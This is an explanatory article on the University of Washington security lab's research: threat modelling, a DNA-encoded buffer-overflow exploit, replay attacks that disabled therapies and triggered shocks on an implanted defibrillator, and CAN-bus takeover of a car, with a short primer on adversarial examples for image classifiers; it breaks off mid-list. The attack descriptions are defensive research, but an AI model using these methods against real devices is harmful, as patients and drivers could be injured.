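# From car and medical-device hacking to adversarial machine learning at the University of Washington

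## The laboratory and how it writes a threat model

The Security and Privacy Research Lab is a computer-security group in the Paul G. Allen School of Computer Science & Engineering at the University of Washington (UW), in Seattle. Its members choose technologies that are new or not yet on the market, work out how an attacker could misuse them, and publish the results so that manufacturers and regulators can act. The lab is known mostly for its attacks. With partners at other universities, its researchers took wireless control of an implantable defibrillator in 2008 and of a car in 2011, and by 2018 they had helped make a stop sign that a neural network classified as a speed limit sign.

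Tadayoshi Kohno founded the lab after he joined the UW faculty in 2006, and for years he ran it with Franziska Roesner. He described its strategy in the National Science Foundation's *Benefits and risks of the 'Internet of Things'* (2015): "We like to look in the places that no one else is looking yet." Once other people show up, he added, the group moves on to the next thing. Roesner still co-directs the lab. David Kohlbrenner, who works on software security and hardware architecture, later joined as a co-director, the lab announced in *Welcome, Prof. David Kohlbrenner!* Kohno left in 2025 for Georgetown University, starting there on 1 August, according to Georgetown's *Trailblazing Computer Scientist and Educator Yoshi Kohno Joins Georgetown*.

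The lab's main targets, by year of publication:

- 2008: an implantable defibrillator, a device in the chest that monitors the heart and gives a shock when the rhythm becomes dangerous (with the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center)
- 2009: three toy robots for the home
- 2010 and 2011: two sedans of the same 2009 model year, first by cable and then by radio (with the University of California San Diego)
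- 2017: the software that analyses DNA
- 2017 to 2018: image-recognition models, by way of stickers on a stop sign (with the University of Michigan and others)
- 2023 to 2024: plugins for ChatGPT, meaning add-ons from outside companies
- 2026: web browsers with a built-in AI agent, a language model that can act through tools

Several researchers appear more than once in that list. Karl Koscher worked on the cars and then on the DNA study. Tamara Denning led the toy-robot paper and later designed a teaching tool discussed below. According to the UW Security and Privacy Research Lab's *People* page, Ivan Evtimov, one of the stop-sign researchers, later joined Facebook's AI red team (a group that attacks its own company's systems to find faults before outside attackers do).

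Kohno gave his criteria for choosing what the group attacks in *Experimental Computer Security Research*, the slides for a talk about the lab's methods. The technology should be very important and changing fast. It should involve users or engineering constraints that are new to security researchers, and the possible harm should be significant. Neither security researchers nor the technology's own specialists should already be handling the problem. He listed studying a technology early in its life as desirable but not required.

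The researchers then choose between depth and breadth. The defibrillator team studied one device thoroughly, which suits a technology that is novel and hard to analyse. The toy-robot team compared three products, partly to learn which weaknesses they shared. Kohno lists four kinds of security research, of which attacks are only one. The lab also builds defensive systems, takes measurements and studies the people who have to live with the technology, and much of its work involves no attack.

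### The security mindset

The security mindset behind these projects is the habit of asking how someone could deliberately make a system fail. *Security Reviews* (2007), the instructions for a winter 2007 course at the University of Washington, uses the phrase and explains why the habit needs teaching. Developers and users notice a slow program or a missing feature, but they usually can't see a lack of security because an insecure product works well until somebody attacks it.

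The course had students practise the mindset. Each group reviewed three real or proposed products over the quarter, one every three weeks. They had to choose products that nobody had publicly reviewed before, which was roughly Kohno's rule for the lab. They could speculate, and a working exploit was welcome but optional, because the aim was to identify what a fuller investigation should examine.

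Kohno explained the idea to undergraduates later that year in *How to think like a security professional* (2007), a post on the course blog. He asked them to imagine an advertisement for a product called the Miracle Foo. Most people would wonder whether they want one, but a person with the security mindset would wonder how somebody might subvert it, and would probably have begun to fill in the details. Kohno argued for teaching this mindset because students could keep applying it to new technologies, even after some of the technologies and topics in his courses went out of date in ten years.

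Bruce Schneier, a well-known writer on security, brought the term to a wider public in his March 2008 essay *The Security Mindset*. He began with a toy ant farm that came with a card instead of ants. The buyer wrote an address on the card, and the company mailed the ants there. Schneier's friend was surprised that one could get ants by mail, but Schneier was more interested in the fact that the company would send live ants to anyone he named. He then turned to Kohno's course and to a student's review of a car dealership, where she had collected her car after a service by giving only her last name. She asked whether a stranger could drive off with a car in the same way.

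Schneier judged from his experience as a practitioner that this way of looking at things was far harder to teach than cryptography or safecracking, which is why the course caught his attention. His evidence that the course worked was the students' blog, but the students had chosen to take the class, and we can't tell from good posts how much of the skill they already had.

Kohno (2008) explains the technical point behind the anecdotes in *Computer Security and Privacy*, his slides for the same course. Reliability concerns accidental failures, while security concerns failures that an intelligent party causes on purpose. This difference changes what counts as a good test. An engineer who worries about accidents may reasonably accept a component that fails on one input in a million, but an attacker who can find that input and send it at will can make the component fail every time.

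### The parts of a threat model

Suspicion alone gives an engineer little to work with. The next step is a threat model, a statement of what needs protection, from whom, and what that attacker wants, knows and can reach. Adrian Sham, in *CSE 484 / CSE M 584 Computer Security*, teaching slides for a later run of the undergraduate course, divided a security review into six parts:

- assets, the things that need protection
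- adversaries, the possible attackers
- threats, the actions an adversary might take to exploit the system
- vulnerabilities, the weaknesses in the system
- risk, which weighs how important the assets are against how likely an exploit is
- defences

Sham's practice case was an airliner with computerised flight controls, where the assets are the passengers' lives and the aircraft itself. Beginners most often confuse the terms "threat" and "vulnerability". Sending a false command to the flight computer would be a threat, and the computer's failure to check who sent it would be a vulnerability. Harm requires both, along with an adversary who can reach the vulnerability, so a list of bugs alone isn't a threat model.

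For an established technology, an engineer can fill in most of this from experience, but nobody has that experience with a new one. Kohno said in his talk that his group breaks things because an experimental attack helps establish who the attackers are, what they might be after, which strategies work and how large the risk is. The threat model is then partly a result of the experiment. The researchers start with a rough guess, test it on a real device, and end with a threat model they can give to the people who build the next version.

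The weakness of the rough guess is that engineers tend to imagine attackers like themselves. To counter this, Denning, Friedman and Kohno (2013) created *The Security Cards*, a deck of 42 cards. Batya Friedman, of the Value Sensitive Design Research Lab in UW's Information School, ran the project with Denning and Kohno. Three of the deck's four dimensions describe the attacker: Adversary's Motivations, Adversary's Resources and Adversary's Methods. The fourth, Human Impact, covers what people stand to lose.

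The card titles show what the designers thought engineers would miss. Besides the expected money and politics, the motivations include curiosity or boredom, self-promotion, and protection. The resources include impunity, which matters for an attacker whom no court will reach. The Human Impact cards extend well beyond stolen data to relationships, emotional wellbeing and the biosphere. In the exercise that Denning and colleagues suggest, groups of three to five people choose a system, read at least one card from each dimension in full, and rank the cards by relevance and risk. The ranking is still the group's opinion. A deck like this can widen the range of attackers that a team considers, but it can't establish how likely any of them is to attack.

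### A worked example: an exploit in a test tube

The DNA study illustrates all six parts well because hardly anyone had thought of the technology as a target. In *Computer Security, Privacy, and DNA Sequencing*, Ney, Koscher and colleagues (2017) asked whether a strand of DNA could take over the computer that analyses it. All five authors worked at UW.

A DNA strand is a chain made from four kinds of chemical units, called bases and written A, C, G and T. A sequencing machine reads many short stretches of DNA in parallel and writes each stretch, or "read", to a text file. Other programs then clean up the file, compress it and piece the reads together. So whoever supplies the DNA also supplies the input to these programs.

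The assets are the computer that processes the file, the secrecy of the genetic data, and the accuracy of the results. A drug company may not want a rival to learn even which species it is sequencing, and a false reading could hide a genetic marker for disease or show one that isn't there.

The attacker is anyone who can get a tube of DNA onto the sequencing machine. This is realistic because laboratories increasingly send their sequencing to outside facilities that run different customers' samples side by side. The attacker needs no network access to the victim's computer, but to take it over she must know which program the victim will run, how that program turns bases into bytes, and where certain functions sit in the computer's memory.

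The attack used a buffer overflow, one of the oldest techniques in computer security. A vulnerable program sets aside a fixed amount of memory for incoming data but doesn't check that the data fits. Data that is too long spills into neighbouring memory, where the computer keeps the address of the next instruction to carry out. An attacker can send data that overwrites this address and so control what the computer does next.

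Ney and colleagues planted this flaw themselves. They modified fqzcomp, an open-source program that compresses DNA files, so that it stored each compressed read in a buffer that was too small. They also switched off three standard protections that make overflows harder to exploit. They acknowledged that this set-up was close to the best possible environment for an attacker. They wanted to know whether the chemistry of DNA would hinder an attack, and an easy software target let them study that separately from the difficulty of exploiting the software.

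The team's program packed four bases into each byte, so the first exploit, which was 94 bytes long, became a strand of 376 bases. The commercial supplier, Integrated DNA Technologies, could not make it. One stretch had 13 Ts in a row, but the service allowed only nine. The padding at the start repeated the same four letters, which can make a strand fold back on itself. Parts of the strand also had too few Cs and Gs, the bases that bind most tightly and keep DNA stable. The strand was also too long for the team's sequencer to read in one piece.

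The second attempt was much shorter, at 43 bytes. It used an obscure feature of bash, a common command-line program, to open a connection from the victim's computer to a server that the researchers controlled. Most of the code consisted of lowercase letters, which in the standard computer encoding all begin with the two bits that stand for C, so the bases were mostly balanced without further changes. The port number was still a problem. The team had planned to use port 3, which is encoded in DNA as ATAT, and changed it to port 9, which is encoded as ATGC. The supplier accepted the new 176-base strand without a warning, at a list price of $89.

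The sequencer produced 811,118 reads in four files. When the researchers fed the first file to the doctored program, it connected to their server at once and gave them control of the machine.

A single misread base breaks the code, and the sequencer reads strands in either direction at random, so about half of the copies come out backwards and useless. In this run, 76.2 percent of the reads had no errors, and 49.1 percent of those ran in the right direction, which left 37.4 percent of all reads with working code. The first read in a file had to be one of these, because the planted buffer was so small that the first read overflowed it. From these figures, Ney and colleagues calculated that any one file would succeed 37.4 percent of the time, and at least one file out of four 84.5 percent of the time. One of the four files worked. That result, from a single run, is consistent with the calculation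 but much too little to confirm it.

The team had installed the flaw they attacked, so the attack didn't show how common such flaws are. To assess the risk, they examined 13 widely used DNA-analysis programs and compared them with software that faces attackers every day, such as web servers. The original fqzcomp had about 23 fixed-size buffers per thousand lines of code, compared with about 3.4 in the web server nginx. The alignment program bwa had 30 calls to strcpy, a function that copies text without checking whether it fits, and nginx had none. But two other alignment programs, bowtie2 and hisat2, also had none, and their rate of fixed-size buffers was about the same as nginx's or lower. The team readily found three existing buffer overflows that crashed programs, but did not build exploits from them.

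They also found a second vulnerability by accident. Facilities save money by sequencing several customers' samples together, with a short DNA tag on each so that software can separate the results afterwards, but the separation is imperfect. The exploit strand was sequenced alongside seven other samples, and 112 reads from one of them, which belonged to another research team, ended up in the exploit's files. Those reads made up 0.007 percent of the other team's data. The exploit sequence also appeared 37 times in the other team's file. Biologists knew about the effect as a source of error. Ney and colleagues considered how an attacker who controls only her own sample and sees only her own results might use it to spy on a stranger's sample or contaminate it.

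**Defences.** The three existing protections that the team disabled would probably have stopped this exploit. Replacing functions like strcpy with versions that check the length of the data would deal with the more common flaws. Screening by DNA suppliers is less promising, because the rules they follow when screening orders cover pathogens and toxins, not computer code.

### The charge of speculation

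Reporters quickly noticed the attack's limits. Offord, in *Researchers Hijack a Computer Using DNA Malware*, noted that it had succeeded on a deliberately weakened system, and Techdirt's *The Ultimate Virus* called it "more a proof of concept than a serious security threat". Peter Ney, the paper's first author, was similarly cautious, telling R&D World that it "remains to be seen how useful this would be".

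This seems right as a description of the risk in 2017. A criminal who wanted a laboratory's data had cheaper ways to get it than ordering custom DNA and hoping for a clean first read. Ney and colleagues argued that it was still prudent to understand the weaknesses before DNA sequencing spread into new uses such as forensics and data storage. In his talk, Kohno made the same case in general terms, saying that researchers need to start early if they are to be proactive rather than reactive. Early repairs may well be cheaper too, but Kohno gave no figure for the saving.

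The argument has a drawback, which Kohno acknowledged. Looking back at the toy robots of 2009, he noted on a slide that the work had come "maybe too early". Nobody can act on a warning about an industry that doesn't exist yet, and researchers have limited time. Success is also hard to verify. Kohno told Georgetown University that if his research succeeds, the public will probably never hear about it, because someone will have dealt with the threat in time. That may be so, but a prevented threat looks the same as one that was never going to arrive, so a fair test of the lab's approach has to rest on cases where a manufacturer or a regulator demonstrably changed something.

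The DNA work had a follow-up in 2022, *Doctoring Direct-to-Consumer Genetic Tests with DNA Spike-Ins*, in which Ney, Kohno and others found that they could manipulate the results of commercial tests by contaminating a sample with DNA they had designed. The attack targets the accuracy of the results, one of the assets in the 2017 threat model, rather than the computer.

### The vocabulary for attacks on machine learning

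In both DNA attacks, the adversary controls only the input. This is also true of most attacks on machine-learning models, and the same threat model applies to them with a few new terms.

A self-checkout till might use a camera to identify a single piece of fruit or veg and decide what to charge. The model behind the camera is a classifier, which assigns one label to an image already cropped to the object. It computes a score for every possible label and picks the highest. A customer who wants to pay the price of an onion for an avocado puts a few small coloured dots on the avocado. Any human can still see what it is, but the classifier labels it an onion. The dots are the perturbation, the alteration that turns an ordinary input into a misleading one. The avocado with the dots on it is an adversarial example, an input that someone has deliberately altered so that the model gets it wrong.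 The shop has a security problem because the customer chose the dots to cause the mistake, whereas a smudge that caused the same mistake by chance would be a reliability problem.

Where she should put the dots depends on what she knows. In a white-box attack, she has a copy of the model with all its internal numbers, so she can calculate how a small change to each pixel would raise or lower the score for "onion" and put the dots where they help most. In a black-box attack, she can only hold things up to the camera and see what the till displays. She then has to experiment, which takes more attempts and gives the staff more time to notice. The takeover of fqzcomp was an extreme case of a white-box attack, since the attackers had written the flaw themselves.

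The comparison does not extend to repair. A programmer can fix a buffer overflow by correcting the line that fails to check the length of its input. The till's mistake comes from the numbers the model learned in training, so there may be no faulty line to correct.

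## Radio attacks on implanted defibrillators

In *Pacemakers and Implantable Cardiac Defibrillators*, Halperin, Heydt-Benjamin and colleagues (2008) examined the Maximo DR, a commercial defibrillator that Medtronic had brought to the US market in 2003. They attacked the device as Medtronic had built it, whereas the DNA exploit relied on a flaw that the researchers had planted themselves. Halperin's team knew of no earlier rigorous public study of a real implant's security.

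Six of the nine authors worked at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, including Kevin Fu, one of the three senior researchers. The other two senior researchers were Kohno at UW and William Maisel, a cardiologist at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center who had hundreds of patients with pacemakers and defibrillators. Fu had trouble interesting the medical profession at first. Many doctors hung up on him, according to a New York Times article excerpted in a post by UW's computer science department.

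### The link between the clinic and the implant

Doctors use a machine called a programmer to read a defibrillator's records and adjust its settings after surgery. Staff hold the programmer's head against the patient's skin over the implant. A magnet in the head closes a switch inside the implant, which then starts broadcasting readings of the heart's electrical activity. The programmer requests the implant's model and serial number, then the stored patient data, and sends any commands the operator chooses. The two devices communicate by radio at around 175 kHz, a band meant for short distances.

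The radio messages were not encrypted, so anyone who picked them up could read them. The implant also didn't authenticate the sender, so it couldn't tell whether a command came from a real programmer. The programmers that the team tried had no technical means of keeping out unauthorised users. The short range protected the patient, as did the difficulty of getting hold of a programmer or building a substitute.

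The team's threat model had three attackers: someone with a commercial programmer, someone who only listens, and someone who also transmits. The paper left out details that would have helped a real attacker.

### Listening

An oscilloscope, which plots voltage over time, showed the radio signals easily but could record only about eight seconds of them. To record whole exchanges, the team used an inexpensive software radio, a general-purpose radio board controlled by programs on an attached computer. The best antennas came from a Medtronic Carelink device and from a pacemaker that surgeons had removed from a patient. A hand-wound coil and a loop made by joining the clips of an oscilloscope probe also worked.

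The researchers still had to turn the signals into data, and they decoded only part of the protocol. For the programmer's transmissions, they could tap the cable that carried the bits to the programming head and compare those bits with the radio signal. The implant had no such cable, so they used the programmer to set the patient's name to a string of As and looked for the repeated letter in the implant's transmissions.

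The implant's broadcasts contained a fictitious patient's private data in plain text, including the patient's name, date of birth, medical ID number, medical history, and the name and phone number of the treating doctor. To find out whether the broadcasts also revealed the heartbeat, the team connected a signal generator to the implant in place of a heart. When they changed the generator's rhythm, the rhythm in the broadcast changed to match.

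An attacker who only listens to the implant's radio changes nothing on the device and has to wait until something makes it transmit, such as a clinic visit.

### Sending

All the active attacks were replay attacks, in which the attacker records a legitimate command and transmits it again. An attacker needs far less understanding to do this than to compose a new command. The team recorded sessions with the clinic's programmer, turned the programmer off, and played the recordings back through the software radio. They did not time the messages around the implant's replies. Many replays failed as a result, so they ran each recording in a loop.

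Replaying a 1.5-second recording made the implant disclose its model and serial number. Replaying a 26-second recording made it disclose the patient's name, diagnosis and other details, so an attacker who transmits doesn't have to wait for a clinic visit to get this data. The team then altered what the implant stored. Changing the patient's name and resetting the clock each took about ten replays on average. After 24 replays, they found that they had switched off all the device's therapies.

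The shock came from a test mode that doctors commonly use during implantation surgery. The device gives a small, precisely timed shock to induce ventricular fibrillation, a potentially lethal rhythm, and the doctors then check that the device detects and stops it. The team put a 100-ohm resistor across the implant's terminals where a heart would be. The test command produced an average peak of 138.4 volts when sent from the programmer. At least three of 30 replays from the software radio succeeded, with an average peak of 137.7 volts.

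The replayed shocks worked even after the team had turned off the automatic therapies. In a patient, a device in that state might start fibrillation and then do nothing to end it. The programmer's software had safeguards to stop a doctor from doing this by accident, but the implant had no such check, so an attacker with a different transmitter could bypass them. Halperin and colleagues concluded that designers should not rely on external equipment to keep an implant safe. If a test exists only to check a function, the implant should block the test while that function is off.

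The magnet turned out not to be a safeguard either. Every replay attack worked with no magnet near the implant.

The evidence for a battery attack is weaker. The team could make the implant keep transmitting, which might drain its battery, but they didn't measure how much power this used. *Groundbreaking study that served as the foundation for securing implantable medical devices* (Allen School News, 2019) says the team demonstrated running down the battery, but the paper doesn't claim this.

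All of these experiments took place on a laboratory bench. Kohno later gave the range as about 10 cm, and the paper gives it as "several centimeters". The researchers used a simple amplifier for many of the replays and did not try longer distances, so the attacks may work from farther away. They also replayed each recording only to the implant it came from, so the experiments don't establish that a shock command captured from one patient's device would work on another's. An eavesdropper would seldom be present when a doctor runs the test that sends this command, but someone with a commercial programmer would not need a recording.

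### Three defences that need no battery

The obvious fix is to add encryption and authentication, but both use energy. A companion article, *Security and Privacy for Implantable Medical Devices* (Halperin, Heydt-Benjamin and colleagues, 2008), put an implant's battery life at five to seven years. Rechargeable batteries were extremely rare, and replacing the device means surgery, which can cause serious infection or death. If the implant used battery power to check each request, an attacker could also drain the battery by sending bad requests.

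The team designed the security hardware to run on energy from the incoming radio signal. They built prototypes on the WISP, a computer the size of a postage stamp that powers itself this way, and called the defences "zero-power" because they draw no power from the implant's battery.

The first prototype is an alarm that chirps through a small buzzer when a radio signal reaches it. To imitate an implant in a chest, the researchers placed it under one centimetre of bacon and on top of four centimetres of ground beef. They measured 84 decibels at the surface of the meat and could easily hear the chirp from a metre away. The buzzer can also vibrate for patients who are in a noisy place or have poor hearing.

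An alarm sounds no matter who sends commands, even a hospital insider with a genuine programmer. But it blocks nothing, and it depends on a patient or bystander noticing it and being able to act in time. Halperin and colleagues suggested that a later version could keep the implant's radio closed until the buzzer had sounded for a while.

The second defence does block commands. The implant and the programmer go through a challenge and response, in which the programmer proves that it holds a secret key without transmitting it:

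1. The manufacturer stores a master key, K<sub>M</sub>, in secure hardware in every programmer. Each implant has an identity number I and its own key K = f(K<sub>M</sub>, I), where f is a function whose output nobody can predict without the master key.
2. The programmer asks for access, and the implant replies with I and a random number N.
3. The programmer works out K from the master key and I, encrypts N with it, and returns the result, R = RC5(K, N). RC5 is an encryption method light enough for very small computers.
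4. The implant does the same calculation. If the results match, it accepts commands.

N should be new each time, so replaying a recorded answer, as in the attacks described above, would fail. The check also comes before the implant turns on anything that uses the battery. The prototype ran the encryption reliably on harvested energy, but it used a fixed N that the programmer knew in advance, so the team did not test the defense against replays.

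This scheme doesn't stop a thief with a genuine programmer. It also doesn't encrypt the communication that follows, so an eavesdropper could still read the patient's data. Its worst weakness is the master key, which programmers in hospitals and ambulances everywhere would need to contain. Anyone who extracted it could compute the key of every implant, and the scheme has no way to cancel a key once it leaks. The paper acknowledges these weaknesses and leaves key management as an open problem.

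The third defence lets the programmer and the device agree on a key without distributing one beforehand. The programmer's radio signal powers the device, which generates a random key and sends it as sound through the patient's body to a microphone held against the skin. The prototype sent 128 bits in 0.4 seconds, at 75 decibels measured through a human hand. The patient can hear and feel the sound, and so has a chance to notice anyone collecting a key. The programmer and the device can then use the key to protect their radio messages over a longer distance.

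The scheme is secure only if nobody else can hear the sound. With the microphone off the skin, the sound fell below 60 decibels, the lowest level the team's meter could register, but a better microphone might still pick it up. The researchers called for more work on this and warned that the electronics producing the sound might also leak the key by radio. Later work on a different scheme, PIN-Vibra, gives some reason for concern. Attackers recovered secrets sent by vibration from the accompanying noise, at distances from several centimetres to a few metres, as Anand and Saxena (2017) recount. Other researchers then tried masking the noise with deliberate sound.

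Halperin and colleagues did not put any of the three into a real implant or claim that they were ready for one.

### The emergency doctor

The companion article describes the main difficulty through two scenarios. In one, an unconscious patient arrives alone at an emergency room, perhaps in a foreign country. The staff use standard equipment to identify the patient's implants, read recent heart data and change the settings. They may need to switch off a defibrillator before operating because it could shock the patient or injure the surgeons. Staff could do all this in 2008 because the devices were open to anybody.

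In the other scenario, the patient decides who may use the implant, and cryptography enforces the decision. This stops an attacker from accessing the implant, but it also stops emergency staff, who might not even discover that the patient has one.

A back door for emergency equipment is the natural compromise, but attackers could use it too. Halperin and colleagues went through several other options:

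- The emergency room could ask the manufacturer or the patient's own clinic for permission over the internet, which fails when the connection does.
- Programmers could carry certificates that expire unless a clinic renews them, so that a stolen machine stops working after a while. Until then it works, and hospitals around the world would have to run the same system.
- The patient could carry the key on a card or bracelet, and might lose it in the accident.
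- The patient could wear a device that guards the implant, with the implant open to everyone whenever the device is absent. An attacker then only has to remove it.

Each of these leaves the conflict in place but moves the failure to a different situation, and the choice depends on which failure is more likely and which does more harm. For a patient with a heart condition, a medical emergency is surely more likely than a radio attack, so a lock that occasionally keeps out a doctor could easily cause more deaths than it prevents.

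Access by touch, as in the sound-based key exchange, looks like the best compromise because it keeps out an attacker across the room but not an emergency doctor, who can always touch the patient. Designers can reasonably ignore an attacker who has physical control of a patient for long, since that person can do harm without hacking anything. A brief touch is harder to dismiss, because the prototype needed less than half a second to send its key. The hospital also needs compatible equipment.

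In *Heart-to-Heart (H2H)*, Rostami, Juels and Koushanfar (2013) proposed another system for authenticating programmers and noted that many implants still lacked a well-designed one. Zhang and colleagues (2024) still described agreeing on a key with an implant as challenging, because an implant has limited computing power, a single battery and no keyboard or screen that a person could reach.

### What patients would accept

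Any of these systems also has to suit the person who lives with it. For *Patients, Pacemakers, and Implantable Defibrillators* (2010), Denning, Borning and colleagues asked patients about this in 17 interviews at the Beth Israel Deaconess clinic in Boston. They excluded four interviews, two because they were incomplete and two because of an irregularity in the questions. The remaining 13 patients had an average age of about 68; nine had pacemakers and four had defibrillators.

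The interviewers showed each patient mock-ups of eight security systems and asked which they liked, which they disliked and which they would choose. Two patients gave answers that the researchers could not classify, which left 11 for the comparison:

| System | Liked | Disliked | Would choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical alert bracelet with a password on the back | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Password as a visible tattoo | 1 | 6 | 1 |
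| Password as a tattoo visible only under ultraviolet light | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Wristband that blocks strangers while worn | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| The same wristband, with a magnet alarm and automatic emergency calls | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| The same wristband, with extra functions the patient picks | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Implant that opens itself when it detects an emergency | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Device that staff hold against the body to gain access | 3 | 0 | 3 |

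None of the patients liked the plain wristband, an idea Denning, Fu and Kohno had themselves published in 2008. The same wristband did much better once it also offered help in an emergency, which suggests that these patients cared more about medical safety than about attackers.

The tattoo had come up repeatedly in the researchers' discussions with security experts, since a patient can't lose one. The researchers doubted that patients would want it and included it to find out. One Jewish participant associated a tattoo on the arm with concentration camps. Others objected to the bracelet and wristbands because they would reveal an illness to strangers or keep reminding the wearer of it. Several disliked the implant that opens itself to access because it would do so without telling them.

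No single system pleased everyone. Denning and colleagues calculated that a choice of three (the device held against the body, the emergency wristband and the ultraviolet tattoo) would give nine of the 11 patients something they liked. But offering several systems would slow emergency room staff, who would have to work out which one a patient had and find the right equipment.

Ten of the 12 patients who gave a clear answer weren't worried that someone might change their implant's settings without permission, and seven of ten weren't worried that medical staff might be locked out. One said, "Anybody that wants to get to me that bad, be my guest." Even so, seven of nine agreed that future implants should have protection. The researchers recognised that counts from so few people at a single clinic are weak evidence about patients in general. The objections are more useful, because a designer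 can act on a good objection even if only one patient raises it.

### How large the risk was

Like the patients, the researchers who carried out the 2008 attack were not worried about the current risk. "Patients today should not be concerned," Kohno said in the University of Washington's announcement of the study. Fu pointed out in SC Magazine's *Pacemakers vulnerable to attack* that the work had taken "a fairly skilled team" and had succeeded only at close range in a laboratory. A Medtronic spokesman told the magazine that safeguards protected the devices from "normal daily interference". That may well have been true, but the study was about deliberate interference.

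The team was concerned about later models. Newer implants already used a second radio band, around 402 to 405 MHz, with a specified range of up to five metres. According to the companion article, a directional antenna and a cheap amplifier might extend that range. As evidence that someone might want to hurt patients, Denning and colleagues cited two incidents in 2007 and 2008 in which hackers caused seizures by putting flashing images on epilepsy support websites.

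No malicious attack on a patient through a heart implant has been publicly confirmed since. Former US Vice President Dick Cheney disclosed in 2013 that his doctors had disabled his implant's wireless functions as a precaution. In 2018, a council of the American College of Cardiology reviewed the risk of hacking and advised against replacing devices or adding monitoring because of it. One of its members, quoted in Medical Xpress' *Can your cardiac device be hacked?* (2018), urged caution about depriving patients of remote monitoring, which has known benefits. When weaknesses in Medtronic heart devices came to light again, US regulators told patients to keep using them, and the company said it had observed no attack, privacy breach or harm, according to Citeline's *Heartburn*.

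No such attacks are known, which is good evidence that they are rare, though an isolated one could be hard to recognise. The implant tested on the bench recorded the date and time of the shock the team triggered, but without authentication a device cannot reliably record who sent the command.

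## Taking control of a car, first by cable and then by radio

A car built around 2009 had dozens of computers from different suppliers on a shared network, whereas an implanted defibrillator is one computer with one radio link. Researchers at UW and the University of California San Diego spent about two years working out what an attacker could do with a car's computers. For *Experimental Security Analysis of a Modern Automobile* (2010), they took over a car through a cable plugged into its diagnostic port. For a follow-up paper a year later, they took over the same model from outside, by routes that included a music CD and a phone call.

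Stefan Savage led the San Diego group and Kohno led the Seattle group. Karl Koscher of UW was the first author of the 2010 paper, with four colleagues from UW and six from San Diego. Stephen Checkoway of San Diego was the first author of the 2011 paper, with five colleagues from San Diego and four from UW. The team did not disclose the make of the car at the time. Kristine White, in *Allen School and UCSD teams earn Test of Time award*, identifies the team's two cars as 2009 Chevrolet Impalas.

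### Control units and the CAN bus

An electronic control unit (ECU) is a small computer that controls part of a car, such as the engine, brakes, door locks or radio. Checkoway, McCoy and colleagues (2011), in *Comprehensive Experimental Analyses of Automotive Attack Surfaces*, cite an estimate that a luxury car has up to 70 ECUs. Their test car had fewer than 30. ECUs need data from one another. For example, a radio that gets louder as the car speeds up needs to receive the car's speed, and seat belts that tighten just before a crash need a warning from sensors elsewhere in the car.

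The units exchange this data over the Controller Area Network (CAN) bus, a shared internal network. CAN is a broadcast network, as Foster and Koscher (2015) explain in *Exploring Controller Area Networks*, so every unit on the wire receives the messages the others send, and acts on the kinds its software recognises. The messages are short. In the 2014 Jeep Cherokee that Valasek and Miller (2015) studied in *Remote Exploitation of an Unaltered Passenger Vehicle*, a message with a particular ID number controls the indicators, and its first byte selects left or right. The ID number identifies the subject of the message, but nothing in the message proves which unit sent it.

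Some of the Jeep's messages also carry a checksum, a number calculated from the rest of the message. If electrical noise garbles the message, the checksum no longer matches and the receiving unit can discard it. In Kohno's terms, this provides reliability but not security, because an attacker who knows the formula can calculate the right checksum for a false message. Valasek and Miller found the formula in the software of the Jeep's parking-assistance unit.

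An attacker who controls one unit can therefore impersonate any other. A brake controller will usually carry out a properly formed command, whether it came from a mechanic's tool or a hijacked radio. Wenyuan Xu, who studied wireless tyre sensors at the University of South Carolina, said in Communications of the ACM's *Hacking Cars*, "It is a bad idea to trust any commands flowing on the CAN bus."

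Most cars have several buses, and the radio and the brakes may be on different ones. In the test car, this separation gave little protection. A few units connect to two buses and pass data between them, and they accept new software over the bus because mechanics need to update them. An attacker on one bus can reprogram such a unit to forward her messages to the other. The researchers at first assumed carmakers separated the buses for security, but people in the industry told them the reasons were often bandwidth and ease of integration.

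### The cable tests

US law requires cars to have a diagnostic port, OBD-II, which mechanics use to read fault codes and update software. The port gives direct access to the car's main buses, and the 2010 team plugged a laptop into it. In their threat model, an attacker had already reached the internal network, and they wanted to know how well the rest of the car would resist the attack.

The team first had to find out what each message did. They wrote a program called CarShark to record traffic on the bus and send messages. They would operate a control, see which message appeared, and send the same message themselves. They also sent random or partly random messages, a technique known as fuzzing, and studied some units' software directly. Fuzzing worked surprisingly well because the range of valid messages is small. The team could do serious damage without fully understanding any of the units.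 Roesner, then a first-year graduate student, told White that they once accidentally turned the car's horn on permanently while experimenting outside the computer science building.

The researchers first removed units from the car and studied them separately on a bench, which was safe and easy to repeat but couldn't show how the whole car would react. They then tested the complete car on jack stands, so that the engine could turn the driven wheels without moving the car. This still wasn't realistic enough for testing the brakes, because the rear wheels stayed still and the brake controller behaved oddly when it received signals that made no sense for a moving car. So the team drove the car on a disused runway at up to 40 miles per hour, while a second car followed and sent commands to the laptop over a wireless link.

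The researchers could make the dashboard show a false speed, a false fuel level and any text they liked. They could also stop the engine, brake individual wheels, or release the brakes and keep them released so that pressing the pedal did nothing. Scientific American's *Highway Robbery* noted that all of this worked regardless of what the driver did. The driver on the runway found it frightening, despite knowing what was coming and having a safety mechanism.

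CNS, UC San Diego's centre for networked systems, later described the 2010 team as having stopped a moving car "from a distance". Only the link between the two cars was remote, because somebody had already plugged a laptop into the one under attack. On the same page, Savage explains that the result drew so much attention because a stolen password has nothing like "the visceral effect of a car's brakes suddenly failing".

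The researchers told car owners not to be overly concerned. In a list of questions and answers accompanying *Experimental Security Analysis of a Modern Automobile* (2010), a news release from the UC San Diego Jacobs School of Engineering, they said that the attack took considerable skill and that they knew of nobody who was targeting cars. But they called the paper a wake-up call for the industry.

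### Why not just cut the brake line?

Critics replied that an attacker has to get inside a car to plug a laptop into it, and that anyone with that access could cut the brake lines instead, which takes less expertise.

Checkoway and colleagues called this criticism justifiable, and it was a fair judgement of the 2010 threat model. Code can do things a cut pipe can't, such as wait for a certain speed before it acts. It can also erase the evidence of its presence after a crash, as the 2010 team had described. But few attackers would need either ability. The criticism depends mainly on whether the attacker has to touch the car at all, which took another experiment to test.

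For the 2011 paper, the team therefore began with the attack surface, meaning all the channels through which an attacker can send input to a system. They separated what the attacker knows from what she can reach. On knowledge they were generous. She can get hold of a car of the same model and take it apart, or pay somebody who has done so, although she can't break strong encryption by brute force. On access they were strict, and they ruled out any direct contact between the attacker and the victim's car. That left three classes of channel:

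- **Indirect physical access.** Somebody else connects the attacker's input to the car. The driver puts in a disc or plugs in a music player, or a mechanic attaches a diagnostic tool that the attacker has infected.
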